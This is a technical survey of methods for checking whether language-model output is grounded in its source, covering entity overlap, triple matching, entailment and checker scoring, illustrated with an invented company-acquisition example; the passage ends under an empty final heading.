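# Entity overlap, knowledge-graph matching and entailment as checks on whether generated text is grounded in its source

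## What a grounding check measures and how checks are scored

A grounding check is an automatic test of whether text from a language model follows from the source material the model was given. When language models summarise articles, answer questions from retrieved documents or turn tables into prose, they sometimes write things that the material does not support. Such content is usually called hallucination. The literature has several words for text without hallucination, and *TRUE* (Honovich, Aharoni and colleagues, 2022), a comparison of twelve metrics on eleven datasets, treats "consistent", "grounded", "faithful" and "factual" as synonyms. "Grounded" is the safest of these because "factual" also suggests "true", which is a different property.

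Most checks take one of two routes. Some extract names, relations or a whole network of facts from the output and look for them in the source, meaning the document, retrieved passages or data that the output should rest on. Others apply a model that judges whether one text follows from another. A short invented source makes it easier to see where the two routes differ:

> Marta Keller founded Norvik Systems in Oslo in 2011. Halden Group bought the company from her in 2019 for 40 million euros. Keller did not stay on as chief executive.

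Here are six sentences that a model might write from it.

| | Output | Grounded? | Change from the source |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) | Norvik Systems was acquired by Halden Group in 2019 | yes | new wording only |
| (b) | Bergen Group bought Norvik Systems in 2019 | no | another buyer |
| (c) | Norvik Systems bought Halden Group in 2019 | no | buyer and company swapped |
| (d) | Halden Group paid 14 million euros | no | 14 for 40 |
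| (e) | Keller stayed on as chief executive | no | "not" dropped |
| (f) | Norvik Systems was sold eight years after it was founded | yes | new wording and a subtraction |

Outputs (a) and (f) pass although neither repeats the source. The definition of hallucination in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (Maynez, Narayan and colleagues, 2020) explicitly excludes paraphrase and anything a reader can infer from the document. To infer (f), the reader has to know that a purchase is also a sale and subtract 2011 from 2019.

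### Grounded, true, and the reference text

Suppose a seventh output reads "Keller founded Norvik Systems in the capital of Norway". Oslo is the capital of Norway, so the addition is correct, but nothing in the source supports it. Honovich and colleagues judge an output only against its source, even when the output is true. They do so because judging whether a statement is true in general depends on the judge's knowledge and beliefs, while whether a given text supports it is a better-defined question. An output can also be grounded but false, as when it repeats 2011 from a source that has the founding year wrong.

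Annotators have to decide where inference ends and outside knowledge begins, and the boundary is not sharp. Maynez and colleagues give the example of an article that mentions Barack Obama and the office of president without connecting them. By their rule, a summary that says "President Obama" contains a hallucination, though few readers would object.

A reference text is a human-written summary, report or answer that serves as a standard of comparison. For the Norvik story, it might be a journalist's own one-sentence summary. Older metrics such as ROUGE, which counts word sequences that two texts share, usually compare the output only with the reference text, not with the source. This is a problem when the reference text is not itself grounded in the source. One popular dataset uses the opening sentences that journalists wrote for BBC articles as reference summaries. Maynez and colleagues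 had annotators check 500 of these sentences against the rest of their articles, and the annotators found unsupported content in 76.9% of them. Most of that content was presumably true, since the journalists knew more than they had put in the rest of the article.

In the same study, over 90% of the content that summarisation models added from outside the article was wrong, so in 2020 a model's ungrounded additions were usually also false. There is reason to expect this link to weaken as models learn more about the world, since 6.6% of such additions were already correct for a model pretrained on general text, against 2.2% for an older design without that pretraining.

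In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) measured the errors that result from using a test of support as a test of factual correctness. Three small open models answered 300 questions, and a human annotator judged whether each of the 900 answers was factually correct. An entailment model then compared each answer with the short reference answers that came with the questions, and flagged any answer they did not entail. It missed 6 false answers and wrongly flagged 468 true ones, about 94% of all the true answers in the set. Even a correct answer fails this test if it adds a correct detail that the reference answers don't entail. GPT-5.4, used as the judge, wrongly flagged 381 answers when the prompt asked for support in the reference answers. When the prompt asked about factual correctness instead, it wrongly flagged only 76, but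 the number of false answers it missed rose from 4 to 47. Valjakka and colleagues accept support as the right target when a summary or an answer has to rest on a given source.

### Names, triples, graphs and entailment

A named entity is a person, organisation, place, date, amount or similar item mentioned in a text, such as "Halden Group", "Oslo" and "40 million euros" in the source above. A program called a named-entity recogniser finds these entities and sorts them by type.

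A triple is a fact in the form subject, relation, object, such as (Halden Group, bought, Norvik Systems). Extracting this one requires replacing "the company" in the source with the company's name. Open information extraction (OpenIE) keeps the text's wording for the relation, while fixed-schema extraction chooses the relation from a set list. *The Factual Inconsistency Problem in Abstractive Text Summarization* (Huang, Feng and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which OpenIE represents the same fact in two ways. "Obama was born in Hawaii" yields (Obama, born in, Hawaii), while "Hawaii is the birthplace of Obama" yields (Hawaii, is the birthplace of, Obama), and the two do not match. Fixed-schema extraction can produce the same triple from both sentences.

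A set of triples forms a knowledge graph, a network with entities as nodes and relations as labelled edges. In the graph of the Norvik source, an edge labelled "founded" runs from Keller to Norvik Systems, and an edge labelled "bought" runs from Halden Group to Norvik Systems.

Checking entailment requires no extraction. In natural-language inference (NLI), a model receives a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it or is neutral towards it. With the Norvik source as the premise, (a) is entailed, (e) is contradicted and "Norvik Systems makes marine sensors" is neutral. An entailment checker is a model that scores how far the source entails a claim from the output. It should give a low score to both contradicted and neutral claims.

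Valjakka and colleagues write R for the text that serves as the standard and c for a claim in the answer. A test of support flags the answer if it contains any claim that R does not support (R ⊭ c). A test of truth flags it only if R contradicts a claim (R ⊨ ¬c) or if a claim is specific and untrue. Lack of support is a much easier condition to meet than contradiction, which explains most of those 468 false alarms.

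Under either rule, one ungrounded claim makes the whole answer count as ungrounded. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a benchmark suite for the factual accuracy of language models, also counts a response as grounded only if every claim in it is supported by the prompt or needs no support. Longer outputs therefore give a checker more chances to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 2% of grounded claims, and its mistakes are independent, it will wrongly flag about 18% of fully grounded outputs with ten claims.

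A grounded answer is not necessarily useful. If asked why revenue fell in the third quarter, a model can reply that the company "faced challenges" and pass any grounding check. *The FACTS Leaderboard* uses a separate test to disqualify such replies.

### Kinds of error

*Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) gives the most useful inventory of errors. It treats a sentence as a description of an event or state, with a predicate that names it, participants, and circumstances such as time and place. Each of these parts can be wrong. The paper's examples come from a short text about the first Ebola vaccine, which the American drug regulator approved in 2019.

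If a summary reports that the regulator rejected the vaccine, that is a relation error. If it reports that the regulator approved a COVID-19 vaccine, that is an entity error. Pagnoni and colleagues also count swapped roles as entity errors, so (b) and (c) both belong in that class. Giving 2014 as the approval date would be a circumstance error. Wrong numbers, such as the price in (d), fit most naturally in the same class as wrong dates.

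Other errors only show up when a sentence is compared with the sentences around it or with the source as a whole. A pronoun can refer to the wrong thing or to nothing, as when "They say" follows a sentence about the vaccine and no "they" has appeared. The text can also include content that is absent from the source, such as a claim about Chinese vaccine trials when the source never mentions China. Two further classes cover false links between statements, such as a wrong order of events, and sentences too ungrammatical to check. Entity errors were among the two most frequent classes in both annotated news datasets.

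Lost negation, as in (e), has no separate class in this scheme, though an annotator could file it under wrong relation. In *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Kryscinski, McCann and colleagues (2019) found it less common in the summarisers of the time than mistakes with names, numbers and pronouns. It still deserves separate attention because it can reverse the meaning while barely changing the words. Huang and colleagues point out that "I am having vacation in Hawaii" and the same sentence with "not" added share nearly all their words and word pairs.

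Many papers use a coarser division into intrinsic and extrinsic errors, but not all define the terms the same way. Maynez and colleagues call an error intrinsic if it misuses material from the source and extrinsic if it brings in material from elsewhere. Huang and colleagues use intrinsic for claims the source contradicts and extrinsic for neutral claims, which the source neither supports nor contradicts. The two definitions usually agree, but they differ on a summary in the Maynez study that called Sadiq Khan a former mayor of London. The error is intrinsic under the first definition but extrinsic under the second, because the article neither supported nor contradicted the claim.

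### Scoring a checker

To score a checker, researchers collect outputs that people have labelled as grounded or ungrounded and compare the labels with the checker's flags. Checker precision is the share of flagged outputs that are ungrounded. Checker recall is the share of ungrounded outputs that the checker flags. The false-alarm rate is the share of grounded outputs that the checker flags.

A paper may instead compute precision and recall for the grounded class, so its figures can't be read as checker precision and recall. *The FACTS Leaderboard* does this when it compares candidate judges on 320 responses with human labels. With the newer of two prompts, GPT-5 has a precision of 89% and a recall of 73% for grounded responses. These figures imply that it flagged 115 responses as ungrounded and was right about 46 of them, so its checker precision was 40% and its checker recall 68%.

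Entity precision describes a summary, so it differs from checker precision, which measures how often a checker's flags are right. In *Entity-level Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, Nan, Nallapati and colleagues (2021) call it "precision-source" and define it as the share of the names in a summary that also occur in the source. A summary with four names, three of them in the source, scores 75%.

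Plain accuracy is a poor summary when one class is much larger than the other, because a checker that never flags anything can look excellent. Laban, Schnabel and colleagues (2021), in *SUMMAC*, faced six datasets in which the share of grounded summaries ran from about 6% to 91%, and chose balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of grounded outputs passed + share of ungrounded outputs flagged)

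A checker that gives every output the same verdict scores 50%, whatever the mix of grounded and ungrounded outputs. The measure requires a yes-or-no decision, so someone has to pick a threshold for the checker's score. Laban and colleagues tuned a separate threshold for each dataset using labelled examples from it, but a user with a new kind of document may not have such examples.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots recall against the false-alarm rate at every threshold, and the area under it equals the probability that a random grounded output scores higher than a random ungrounded one. Suppose two grounded outputs score 0.9 and 0.7 and two ungrounded ones score 0.8 and 0.2. The grounded output scores higher in three of the four pairs, so AUROC is 0.75. Scoring at random would give 0.5 on average. *BUMP*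 (2022), a benchmark that pairs summaries with minimally altered, unfaithful versions, also reports how often a check gives the altered version the lower score. This measure is narrower than AUROC because it only compares summaries of the same article.

Many papers report correlation with human ratings instead. Pearson's r measures how closely two sets of numbers follow a straight line, and Spearman's coefficient compares only their rank order. For both, 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none. *Assessing Semantic Consistency in Data-to-Text Generation* (Huidrom, Lorandi and colleagues, 2025) tested 29 methods on texts whose source was a set of triples, and the best reached a Pearson's r of 0.64 on one dataset and 0.73 on the other. Correlation also depends on what the raters judged. In the study by Maynez and colleagues, entailment scores had a Spearman correlation of 0.43 with ratings of groundedness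 and 0.26 with ratings of truth.

A metric can correlate well with human judgement across systems yet fail to separate good from bad summaries within any one of them. This happens when one summariser makes many errors and also writes in a style that the metric happens to score low. Pagnoni and colleagues saw this pattern in their data and therefore report partial correlations, which hold the system and the dataset constant. Honovich and colleagues report AUROC because they have a more basic objection, that a correlation across systems gives little idea of how well a metric judges a single text.

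### Why the share of ungrounded outputs matters

Suppose a model writes 1,000 outputs, 100 of them ungrounded, and a checker has 80% recall and a 10% false-alarm rate. The checker flags 80 of the 100 ungrounded outputs and 90 of the 900 grounded ones. Of its 170 flags, 80 are correct, so its precision is 47%. Its balanced accuracy is 85%, the mean of its 80% recall and the 90% of grounded outputs it leaves unflagged. Its plain accuracy is 89%, while a checker that never flagged anything would score 90%.

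The checker itself has not changed in the other two rows below. Only the mix of outputs has.

| Ungrounded outputs per 1,000 | Right flags | False alarms | Checker precision | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 400 | 50 | 89% | 85% |
| 100 | 80 | 90 | 47% | 85% |
| 20 | 16 | 98 | 14% | 85% |

Overlooking how precision depends on the share of ungrounded outputs is the base-rate fallacy. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) notes that summaries based on the ROC curve do not reveal this dependence, because they do not vary with that share. Precision measured on a test set that is half ungrounded is therefore a poor guide to precision on a system that errs once in fifty outputs.

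The middle row is realistic for 2025 models, since selected models on the leaderboard in the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025) had hallucination rates between about 6% and 21%. The bottom row is similar to a case in citation checking, where *HALLMARK* (2026) estimates that if 2% of entries were bad, only 4% of GPT-5.1's flags would be right.

For a given mix of grounded and ungrounded outputs, precision depends on the ratio of recall to the false-alarm rate, so a cautious checker can have higher precision. One with a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 2% would flag 78 outputs in the middle row, 60 of them correctly, for a precision of 77%. Its balanced accuracy is 79%, six points below the other checker's, and it misses 40 ungrounded outputs, compared with 20 for the other.

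## Matching names: the entity-overlap metric of Nan and colleagues

The simplest extraction-based check compares only names. Most later scores of this kind are variations on precision-source, which Nan and colleagues introduced in 2021.

### How the score works

A recogniser marks the names in the summary, and the program then searches the source for each one:

precision-source = N(h ∩ s) / N(h)

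Here N(h) is the number of names in the summary h, and N(h ∩ s) is the number of those names that have a match in the source s. In one of the paper's examples, BART, a pretrained model fine-tuned to summarise news, wrote that people in Italy and the Netherlands were likely to drink less coffee than people in the UK. The article mentioned Italy and the Netherlands but not the UK, so the summary scores 2/3.

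A name of several words counts as matched if any n-gram from it (a run of one or more consecutive words) occurs in the source, ignoring case. A match on a single stopword, such as "the", does not count. The rule allows for shortened names, so "Barack Obama" in a summary is matched even if the source contains only "Obama".

Nan and colleagues check only seven types of entity, listed in the paper's appendix: people, buildings and other facilities, countries and cities, organisations, nationalities and religious or political groups, other locations such as mountain ranges, and named events. They left out dates, times and numerals because the same value can be written in too many ways to match reliably. Their code uses spaCy's *en_core_web_lg*, a general-purpose recogniser with 18 types, so the check also excludes products, works of art, laws and languages.

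Three companion scores compare the summary with the reference text t instead of the source:

precision-target = N(h ∩ t) / N(h)

recall-target = N(h ∩ t) / N(t)

F1-target = 2 × precision-target × recall-target / (precision-target + recall-target)

Suppose the reference text for the Norvik story is "Halden Group bought Marta Keller's Norvik Systems". Output (a), which mentions only the two companies, has a precision-target of 100%, a recall-target of 67% and an F1 of 80%. The sentence "Marta Keller founded Norvik Systems in Oslo" is fully grounded, but its precision-target is 67% because the reference text doesn't mention Oslo. These three scores measure whether a summary picks the same names as a human writer, not whether it is grounded in the source.

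### The score on the six Norvik outputs

The table gives precision-source for the six outputs under the published rule and two stricter ones, assuming that the recogniser marks every name correctly.

| Output | Grounded? | Published rule | Whole name must match | Whole name, with dates and amounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) new wording | yes | 2/2 | 2/2 | 3/3 |
| (b) Bergen Group as buyer | no | 2/2 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
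| (c) buyer and company swapped | no | 2/2 | 2/2 | 3/3 |
| (d) 14 million for 40 million | no | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/2 |
| (e) "not" dropped | no | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/1 |
| (f) "eight years after" | yes | 1/1 | 1/1 | 1/2 |

Under the published rule, all six outputs get a perfect score, so the check misses all four ungrounded ones. Output (b) passes because the word "Group" occurs in the source, as part of "Halden Group". "Paul Keller" would also pass, because the surname matches. Matching whole names flags (b), but it would also flag "Barack Obama" in a summary of an article that only says "Obama".

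The published rule misses the wrong price in (d) because it doesn't check amounts. Whole-name matching with dates and amounts catches it but also wrongly flags (f), since "eight years" appears nowhere in the source. Adding amounts to the published rule would not help with (d), because "million" and "euros" both occur in the source.

No rule for matching names can catch (c) or (e), because swapping the buyer and the company leaves the set of names unchanged, and "not" isn't a name. Nan and colleagues acknowledged that wrong relations between correct names are much harder to identify, and left them to later work.

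Two studies give different estimates of how often models misuse names from the source. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, labelled 2,838 entities in 800 BART summaries of BBC articles and classed 55 of them, about 2%, as misused names from the source. Akani, Favre and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing named entity hallucination risk to ensure faithful summary generation*, found a higher rate in summaries of CNN and Daily Mail articles, where annotators judged that about 10% of the entities present in the source were used incorrectly.

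### Results on news summaries

Nan and colleagues first scored human-written reference summaries. About 97% of the names in CNN/DailyMail references had a match in the article, as did about 91% in Newsroom, another news dataset. In XSum, a BBC dataset that uses each article's opening sentence as the reference, about 79% had a match. Journalists often give a full name or a place in the first sentence and don't repeat it.

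XSum also allows a rough estimate of how much the check misses. About 33% of its test references contain at least one name with no match in the source. Maynez and colleagues found unsupported content in 76.9% of the XSum references they studied. If that rate is typical, the check can flag at most 43% of the ungrounded references, even if every flag is right.

Nan and colleagues suspected that models learn to invent names from such references, so they deleted every reference sentence that contained an unmatched name. This removed about a third of XSum's training examples. BART's precision-source on XSum rose from 93.6% to 98.2%, while ROUGE-1, the single-word version of ROUGE, fell from 45.6 to 45.4. A model could also raise its precision-source by writing fewer names, and the target-side scores imply that the retrained model wrote about 6% fewer. Most of the names that disappeared had no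 match in the source, so the improvement is largely real.

Both scores come from a filtered test set containing only articles whose reference summary uses no names from outside the article. On the full XSum test set, Akani and colleagues found that about 28% of the entities in BART's summaries were absent from the article, a precision-source of roughly 72%. They also counted quantities and used a different recogniser, so their figure isn't directly comparable with the 93.6% on the filtered set. Still, 93.6% is probably far too high for ordinary XSum articles.

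There is little evidence of how accurate the metric is. Nan and colleagues checked ten XSum references by hand and found no mistakes by the recogniser or the matching rule. Ten references contain about 20 names, and a method that is wrong 14% of the time would still make no errors on 20 names about 5% of the time. spaCy reports precision and recall of about 85% for its recogniser across all 18 types. A name that the recogniser misses is never looked up, so it can't be flagged. The ten references were also written by journalists, who are unlikely to invent a name like "Bergen Group", so the check does little to measure the errors that the lenient matching rule misses.

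### Aliases and abbreviations

Strict matching, by contrast, flags many entities that the source supports. Akani and colleagues had three annotators examine 145 entities from generated summaries that had no exact match in the article. By their percentages, about 86 were in the article in another form, such as a different spelling or date format. Another 17 were absent but could be inferred from it, as "USA" can be from "New York". Only about 42, or 29%, were hallucinated. Even counting the few variants and inferable entities that the summaries used incorrectly, fewer than 40% of an exact-match check's flags would have been correct. Nan and colleagues' metric would avoid some of these false alarms because it excludes dates and quantities, and its n-gram rule would remove others.

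The n-gram rule does not help when two names for the same thing share no word. Katwe, Balabantaray and Vittala (2026), in *CHI*, give a medical example in which the source has "myocardial infarction", the reference text "MI" and the summary "heart attack". Their entity score, the Entity Hallucination Index (EHI), treated these as three different entities. As a result, this accurate summary scored 0.272, lower than a summary with invented conditions, which scored 0.298. When they mapped each term to its concept in UMLS, a large medical vocabulary, the accurate summary scored higher, at 0.470 against 0.345. Across 50 medical articles, however, the mean gain was only 0.007, so the mapping matters mainly for text full of synonyms.

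Entity linking applies the same idea to general text. A program assigns each name an identifier from a knowledge base and compares the identifiers instead of the words. Dong, Wieting and Verga linked names to Wikidata, which lists 18 written forms for the United States, in *Faithful to the Document or to the World?* (2022). Linking would also separate Bergen Group from Halden Group if both had entries, but small private companies often have none. A wrong link also introduces a new error.

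Even with linking, Dong and colleagues found that 59.9% of the locations in XSum references were missing from the article, whereas Nan and colleagues had found only about 21% of all names missing. Part of the gap must come from the types of entity counted, but the matching methods also differ. Nan and colleagues accept any shared word anywhere in the article, while Dong and colleagues require the linker to find the same entity in both the reference and the article. A precision-source figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the matching rule.

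### Names that are absent from the source but true

Cao and colleagues also checked whether the entities that BART had added were true, using Wikipedia and web searches where necessary.

| Status of the entity | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the source | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Not supported, but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Not supported, and false or unverifiable | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the source but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

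Slightly more than half of the unsupported additions were true. In one case, the article mentioned only "Mr Juncker", and BART called him European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker. A grounding check should flag this addition, but Maynez and colleagues argued that additions are acceptable if they improve the summary and agree with background knowledge.

How accurate name matching appears depends on the standard used to judge it. Cao and colleagues tested a simple check that flags any entity that does not occur in the source. It was 92.9% accurate at separating supported from unsupported entities, after they had removed the misused ones. When judged on whether entities were true, it was 81.3% accurate. About 85% of the entities in the data were true, so a check that never flagged anything would have been more accurate.

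To judge truth, they compared two probabilities for each entity. The prior is the probability a language model assigns to the entity based only on the rest of the summary. The posterior is the probability a second model assigns when it is also given the source. False additions tended to score low on both. A nearest-neighbour classifier, which labels each entity according to the most similar labelled examples, used these two numbers and the word-overlap result. It was 91.0% accurate on truth and 93.1% accurate on support, but the support result was barely better than word overlap alone. When it sorted entities into all three classes, it found only 56% of the false additions.

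*HalluEntity* (2025) has since provided 18,785 labelled entities from ChatGPT-written biographies for testing detectors that rely on a model's uncertainty. Those detectors estimate whether an entity is true without matching it against a source.

A knowledge base is another way to recognise true additions. Dong and colleagues describe an article about a fire in Wimblington, whose reference summary places the fire in Cambridgeshire. The article never mentions the county, but Wikidata links the village to it. Of the locations in XSum summaries that were missing from the articles, 31.6% were one link away from an entity in the article. Extending the search to two or three links found almost no more of these locations, while the average number of facts per article grew from 790 at one link to 5,365 at two.

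Such a link is weak evidence that a summary is right, because there are hundreds of facts around each article and a wrong name can also be one link away from something in the source. Wikidata is also incomplete, and the current office-holders it lists may not be the people who held office in the year the article appeared. If the check accepted linked names for the Norvik story, "Norway" would pass because it is linked to Oslo, and the check would become a partial test of truth.

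### Later scores built on entity overlap

Akani and colleagues defined Named Entity Hallucination Risk (NEHR), the complement of precision-source, as the percentage of a summary's entities that are absent from the source. They used it to choose between summaries. The summariser generates many candidates for one article, and the program keeps those with the lowest NEHR, then selects the one to which the summariser assigned the highest probability. Their matching allows for variant forms of a name.

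On XSum this cut the average risk from 27.7% to 6.9% compared with standard decoding, but ROUGE-1 fell from 45.3 to 40.2. In a human check of ten articles, the share of correctly used entities rose from 49% to 62%. The sample is tiny and the two annotators often disagreed at first. Even so, more than a third of the entities were still wrong, which is a much larger problem than the 6.9% risk suggests.

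EHI mixes the source with the reference text. It has also served as a training signal: *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* (2025), an account of a competition in writing meeting minutes, describes an entry that rewarded BART for a high EHI. Katwe and colleagues give the formula as

EHI = (e^PH + e^EF) / (e^PH + e^EF + e^NH + e^OF + e^LF)

EF measures the overlap between source, reference text and summary, PH the overlap between reference text and summary, and OF the overlap between source and summary. NH is the share of the summary's names found in neither the source nor the reference text, and LF is meant to capture names that the summary leaves out. OF appears only in the denominator, so overlap with the source can lower the score. For a summary with exactly the same names as the reference text, EHI is 0.503 if the source also has exactly those names and 0.505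 if it has none of them. All five factors lie between 0 and 1, so the score can't exceed about 0.64, yet the paper reports 0.92 for one of its worked cases.

EHI agrees only weakly with human judgement. Across 1,600 news summaries, it had a Spearman correlation of 0.058 with ratings of consistency with the source, against 0.38 for MiniCheck, an entailment checker. EHI did better at ranking the 16 summarisers by average quality, with 0.58 against MiniCheck's 0.41, but that average includes coherence, fluency and relevance as well as consistency. For consistency alone, EHI scored 0.15 and MiniCheck 0.35.

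The more useful part of *CHI* is a separate check for numbers. It accepts a number that equals one in the source, differs from it by at most 5%, or can be calculated from the source's numbers. It also converts relative dates such as "last Tuesday" into calendar dates. These rules would flag the 14 million in (d) and could accept the eight years in (f), but they would also accept 41 million where the source has 40 million. As written, any one kind of match is enough, so the check could accept 2018 where the source has 2019, because the two years differ by far less than 5% as plain numbers.

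Entity scores are least useful where the errors contain no names. Schmidtová, Dušek and Mahamood (2025), in *Real-World Summarization*, compared automatic scores with human judgements of 120 short hotel descriptions written by a language model. A typical error in this kind of text is to call a hotel "pet-friendly" when the source never mentions pets. A good overlap score should fall as more annotators report a hallucination, so its correlation with their reports should be near −1. Entity overlap had a correlation of −0.05, compared with −0.55 for overlap of adjectives alone, −0.63 for plain word overlap and −0.67 for an entailment model.

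## Matching extracted relations: the factual-accuracy metric of Goodrich and colleagues

Name matching misses swapped roles, as in (c). Matching triples could catch these, since (Halden Group, bought, Norvik Systems) and (Norvik Systems, bought, Halden Group) are different facts. Goodrich, Rao and colleagues (2019) developed a triple-matching metric at Google, described in *Assessing The Factual Accuracy of Generated Text*. *Evaluating Factual Consistency of Texts with Semantic Role Labeling* (2023) credits them with the first reference-based estimate of factuality for generated summaries. As defined, however, their metric ignores most swapped roles, and how well it detects other errors depends on how reliably a program can extract triples.

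### How the score works

The program extracts one set of triples, F_G, from the generated text and another, F_T, from the reference text. It keeps a generated triple only if some triple from the reference text has the same subject and the same relation. The score is the share of the kept triples whose object matches too:

factual accuracy = |F_G′ ∩ F_T′| / |F_G′|

The primes mark the filtered sets. Suppose the reference text is "Brad Pitt was born in 1963" and the generated text has 1961. The triples have the same subject and relation but different objects, so the factual-accuracy score is 0. ROUGE-1 is 0.83, because five of the six words match. Goodrich and colleagues also give a real example, in which a summariser gave the actor Peter Duryea's birth year as 1907, the year his father was born.

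A short reference text leaves out many true facts, and the filter keeps the metric from counting them as errors when they appear in the generated text. This makes the score closer to a test of contradiction than a test of support. If the generated text invents a university degree and the reference text doesn't mention education, the score doesn't change.

The summariser in these experiments wrote opening sections for Wikipedia articles, and the metric compared them with the real opening sections. The score therefore measures agreement with a human writer rather than grounding in the source. Zhu, Hinthorn and colleagues (2020), in *Enhancing Factual Consistency of Abstractive Summarization*, made triple matching a grounding check by comparing summaries with the article instead, because even a good reference summary may omit important facts.

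### Three kinds of extractor

Goodrich and colleagues compared OpenIE with two fixed-schema extractors. One of these first marks names with a recogniser and uses a coreference program to link pronouns and descriptions to them. A small transformer then takes each sentence that contains two entities, with one marked as subject and the other as object, and estimates the probability of each relation. If the recogniser misses a name, the transformer cannot identify relations involving it.

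The other fixed-schema extractor is an end-to-end transformer. It takes the whole text, prefixed with the main subject's name, and outputs a list of triples that use Wikidata relations such as "educated at".

A biography of Christopher Simon, an Australian actor and producer, shows how the extractors differ. OpenIE produced more than thirty triples, many of them near-duplicates, such as (Simon, is producer of, films) and (Simon, is also producer of, such films). Others were nonsense, such as (Rent, To Room is, Delivery), which runs together two film titles. The end-to-end model produced four clean triples, for his date of birth, citizenship, place of birth and occupation. The classifier found only his date of birth and citizenship. Neither fixed-schema extractor returned any of the films the biography lists, so a metric using either one would miss an invented film credit.

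Goodrich and colleagues needed millions of labelled examples to train these models, and they made them without human annotators by aligning Wikipedia with Wikidata. They treated the topic of each article as the subject and every other entity in it as a possible object. If Wikidata listed a relation between the two, the pair became a positive example, and otherwise an example of "no relation". This gave the classifier 2.9 million positive and 34 million negative examples, and the end-to-end model 2.5 million texts.

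The labels include both false negatives and false positives. Wikidata is incomplete, so a fact that the article clearly states may be labelled "no relation". A sentence about someone's return to Sydney would be labelled as stating her place of birth if Wikidata lists Sydney as her birthplace.

| Extractor | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relation classifier | 63.5% | 68.6% | 66.0% |
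| End-to-end | 71.7% | 56.2% | 63.0% |
| End-to-end, after removing sentences without entities | 72.2% | 61.0% | 66.1% |

Precision here is the share of extracted triples that match a label, and recall is the share of labelled triples that the extractor finds. The precision figures are too low. Two people checked the extracted facts that were counted as wrong in 30 articles and agreed that the text stated 77.8% of those from the end-to-end model. If that share is typical, and the text stated every fact that matched a label, the model's precision was about 94%. The same correction gives the classifier a precision of about 80%. The two people did not look for facts that the models had missed, so the recall figures remain uncorrected.

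Quality also varied greatly by relation. The end-to-end model had 93% precision and 98% recall for dates of birth, but 59% precision and 49% recall for cast members.

### The corruption test and the human ratings

To test how the metrics respond to errors, Goodrich and colleagues swapped dates, places and people within Wikipedia opening sections. In their example, they swapped Barack Obama's birthday with his wedding day, and Honolulu with Chicago. The corrupted texts still scored 97% on ROUGE-1, since nearly all the words remained. They scored 87% with OpenIE matching, 65% with the end-to-end model and 59% with the relation classifier.

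The paper gives the expected accuracy as 31%, but defines this figure as the ratio of corrupted facts to all facts. If 31% is the correct accuracy, every metric's score was far too high. If the definition is taken literally, 31% of the facts were wrong and the correct accuracy was 69%, which would make the end-to-end model's score nearly exact and the classifier's too low. The ROUGE and OpenIE scores were too high on either reading.

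Four raters then scored the factual accuracy of 30 generated texts about actors and 30 on all topics, using a scale from 1 to 5. The table gives each metric's Spearman correlation with the raters' scores.

| Metric | Actors | All topics |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 | 0.583 | 0.384 |
| ROUGE-2 | 0.639 | 0.435 |
| OpenIE | 0.258 | 0.128 |
| Relation classifier | 0.523 | 0.250 |
| End-to-end | 0.645 | 0.314 |
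| End-to-end, after removing sentences without entities | 0.668 | 0.453 |

The best variant beat ROUGE-2, which counts shared word pairs, by 0.029 on actors and 0.018 on all topics. With 30 texts, the 95% confidence interval around 0.453 runs from roughly 0.1 to 0.7, so these leads are no evidence that triple matching is better. On all topics, the plain end-to-end model scored below all three versions of ROUGE that the paper tested. There is stronger evidence that OpenIE performs poorly, because it came last in both sets by a wide margin.

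The ratings also suit the metric's design because raters were told to ignore any claim that the reference text neither supported nor refuted, which is close to what the filter does. A text full of invented claims about subjects the reference text doesn't mention could get a high rating as long as its few checkable claims were right.

### What the filter drops

The table below applies the metric to three of the Norvik outputs, using the source instead of the reference text and assuming a perfect extractor.

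| Output | Triple from the output | Source triple with the same subject and relation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (a) new wording | (Norvik Systems, owned by, Halden Group) | (Norvik Systems, owned by, Halden Group) | match |
| (b) another buyer | (Bergen Group, bought, Norvik Systems) | none | dropped |
| (b) another buyer | (Norvik Systems, owned by, Bergen Group) | (Norvik Systems, owned by, Halden Group) | error |
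| (c) roles swapped | (Norvik Systems, bought, Halden Group) | none | dropped |
| (c) roles swapped | (Halden Group, owned by, Norvik Systems) | none | dropped |

The metric detects the wrong buyer in (b) only if the schema stores the purchased company as the subject. If the buyer is the subject, the source has no triple about Bergen Group, so the metric excludes the false claim. It also excludes the swapped roles in (c) under either schema, unless the source mentions an owner of Halden Group or something that Norvik Systems had bought.

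The metric can catch the wrong price in (d) only if the schema has a relation for the amount paid. It misses the lost negation in (e) whether or not the extractor accounts for the word "not". If the extractor ignores the word, it finds (Norvik Systems, chief executive, Keller) in both texts, and the metric counts a match. If the extractor accounts for it, it finds no such triple in the source, so the filter drops the claim. Goodrich and colleagues list negation among their models' weaknesses.

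The filter can also cause false alarms, because it treats any different object as a contradiction. Simon is both an actor and a producer, so if the extractor finds only "actor" in the source and "producer" in the output, the metric counts a correct claim as an error. The end-to-end model's recall for occupations was 58%. If its misses are independent, it would find "actor" but miss "producer" in about 24% of sources that state both.

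Zhu and colleagues use a broader rule. They sort each summary triple into one of three groups:

- a correct hit, if the article contains the same triple
- a wrong hit, if the article has the same relation with the same subject but another object, or with the same object but another subject
- a miss, in all other cases.

This rule catches (b) in either direction, because the same company has a different buyer in the source. It still misses the swapped roles in (c).

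### What happens without the filter

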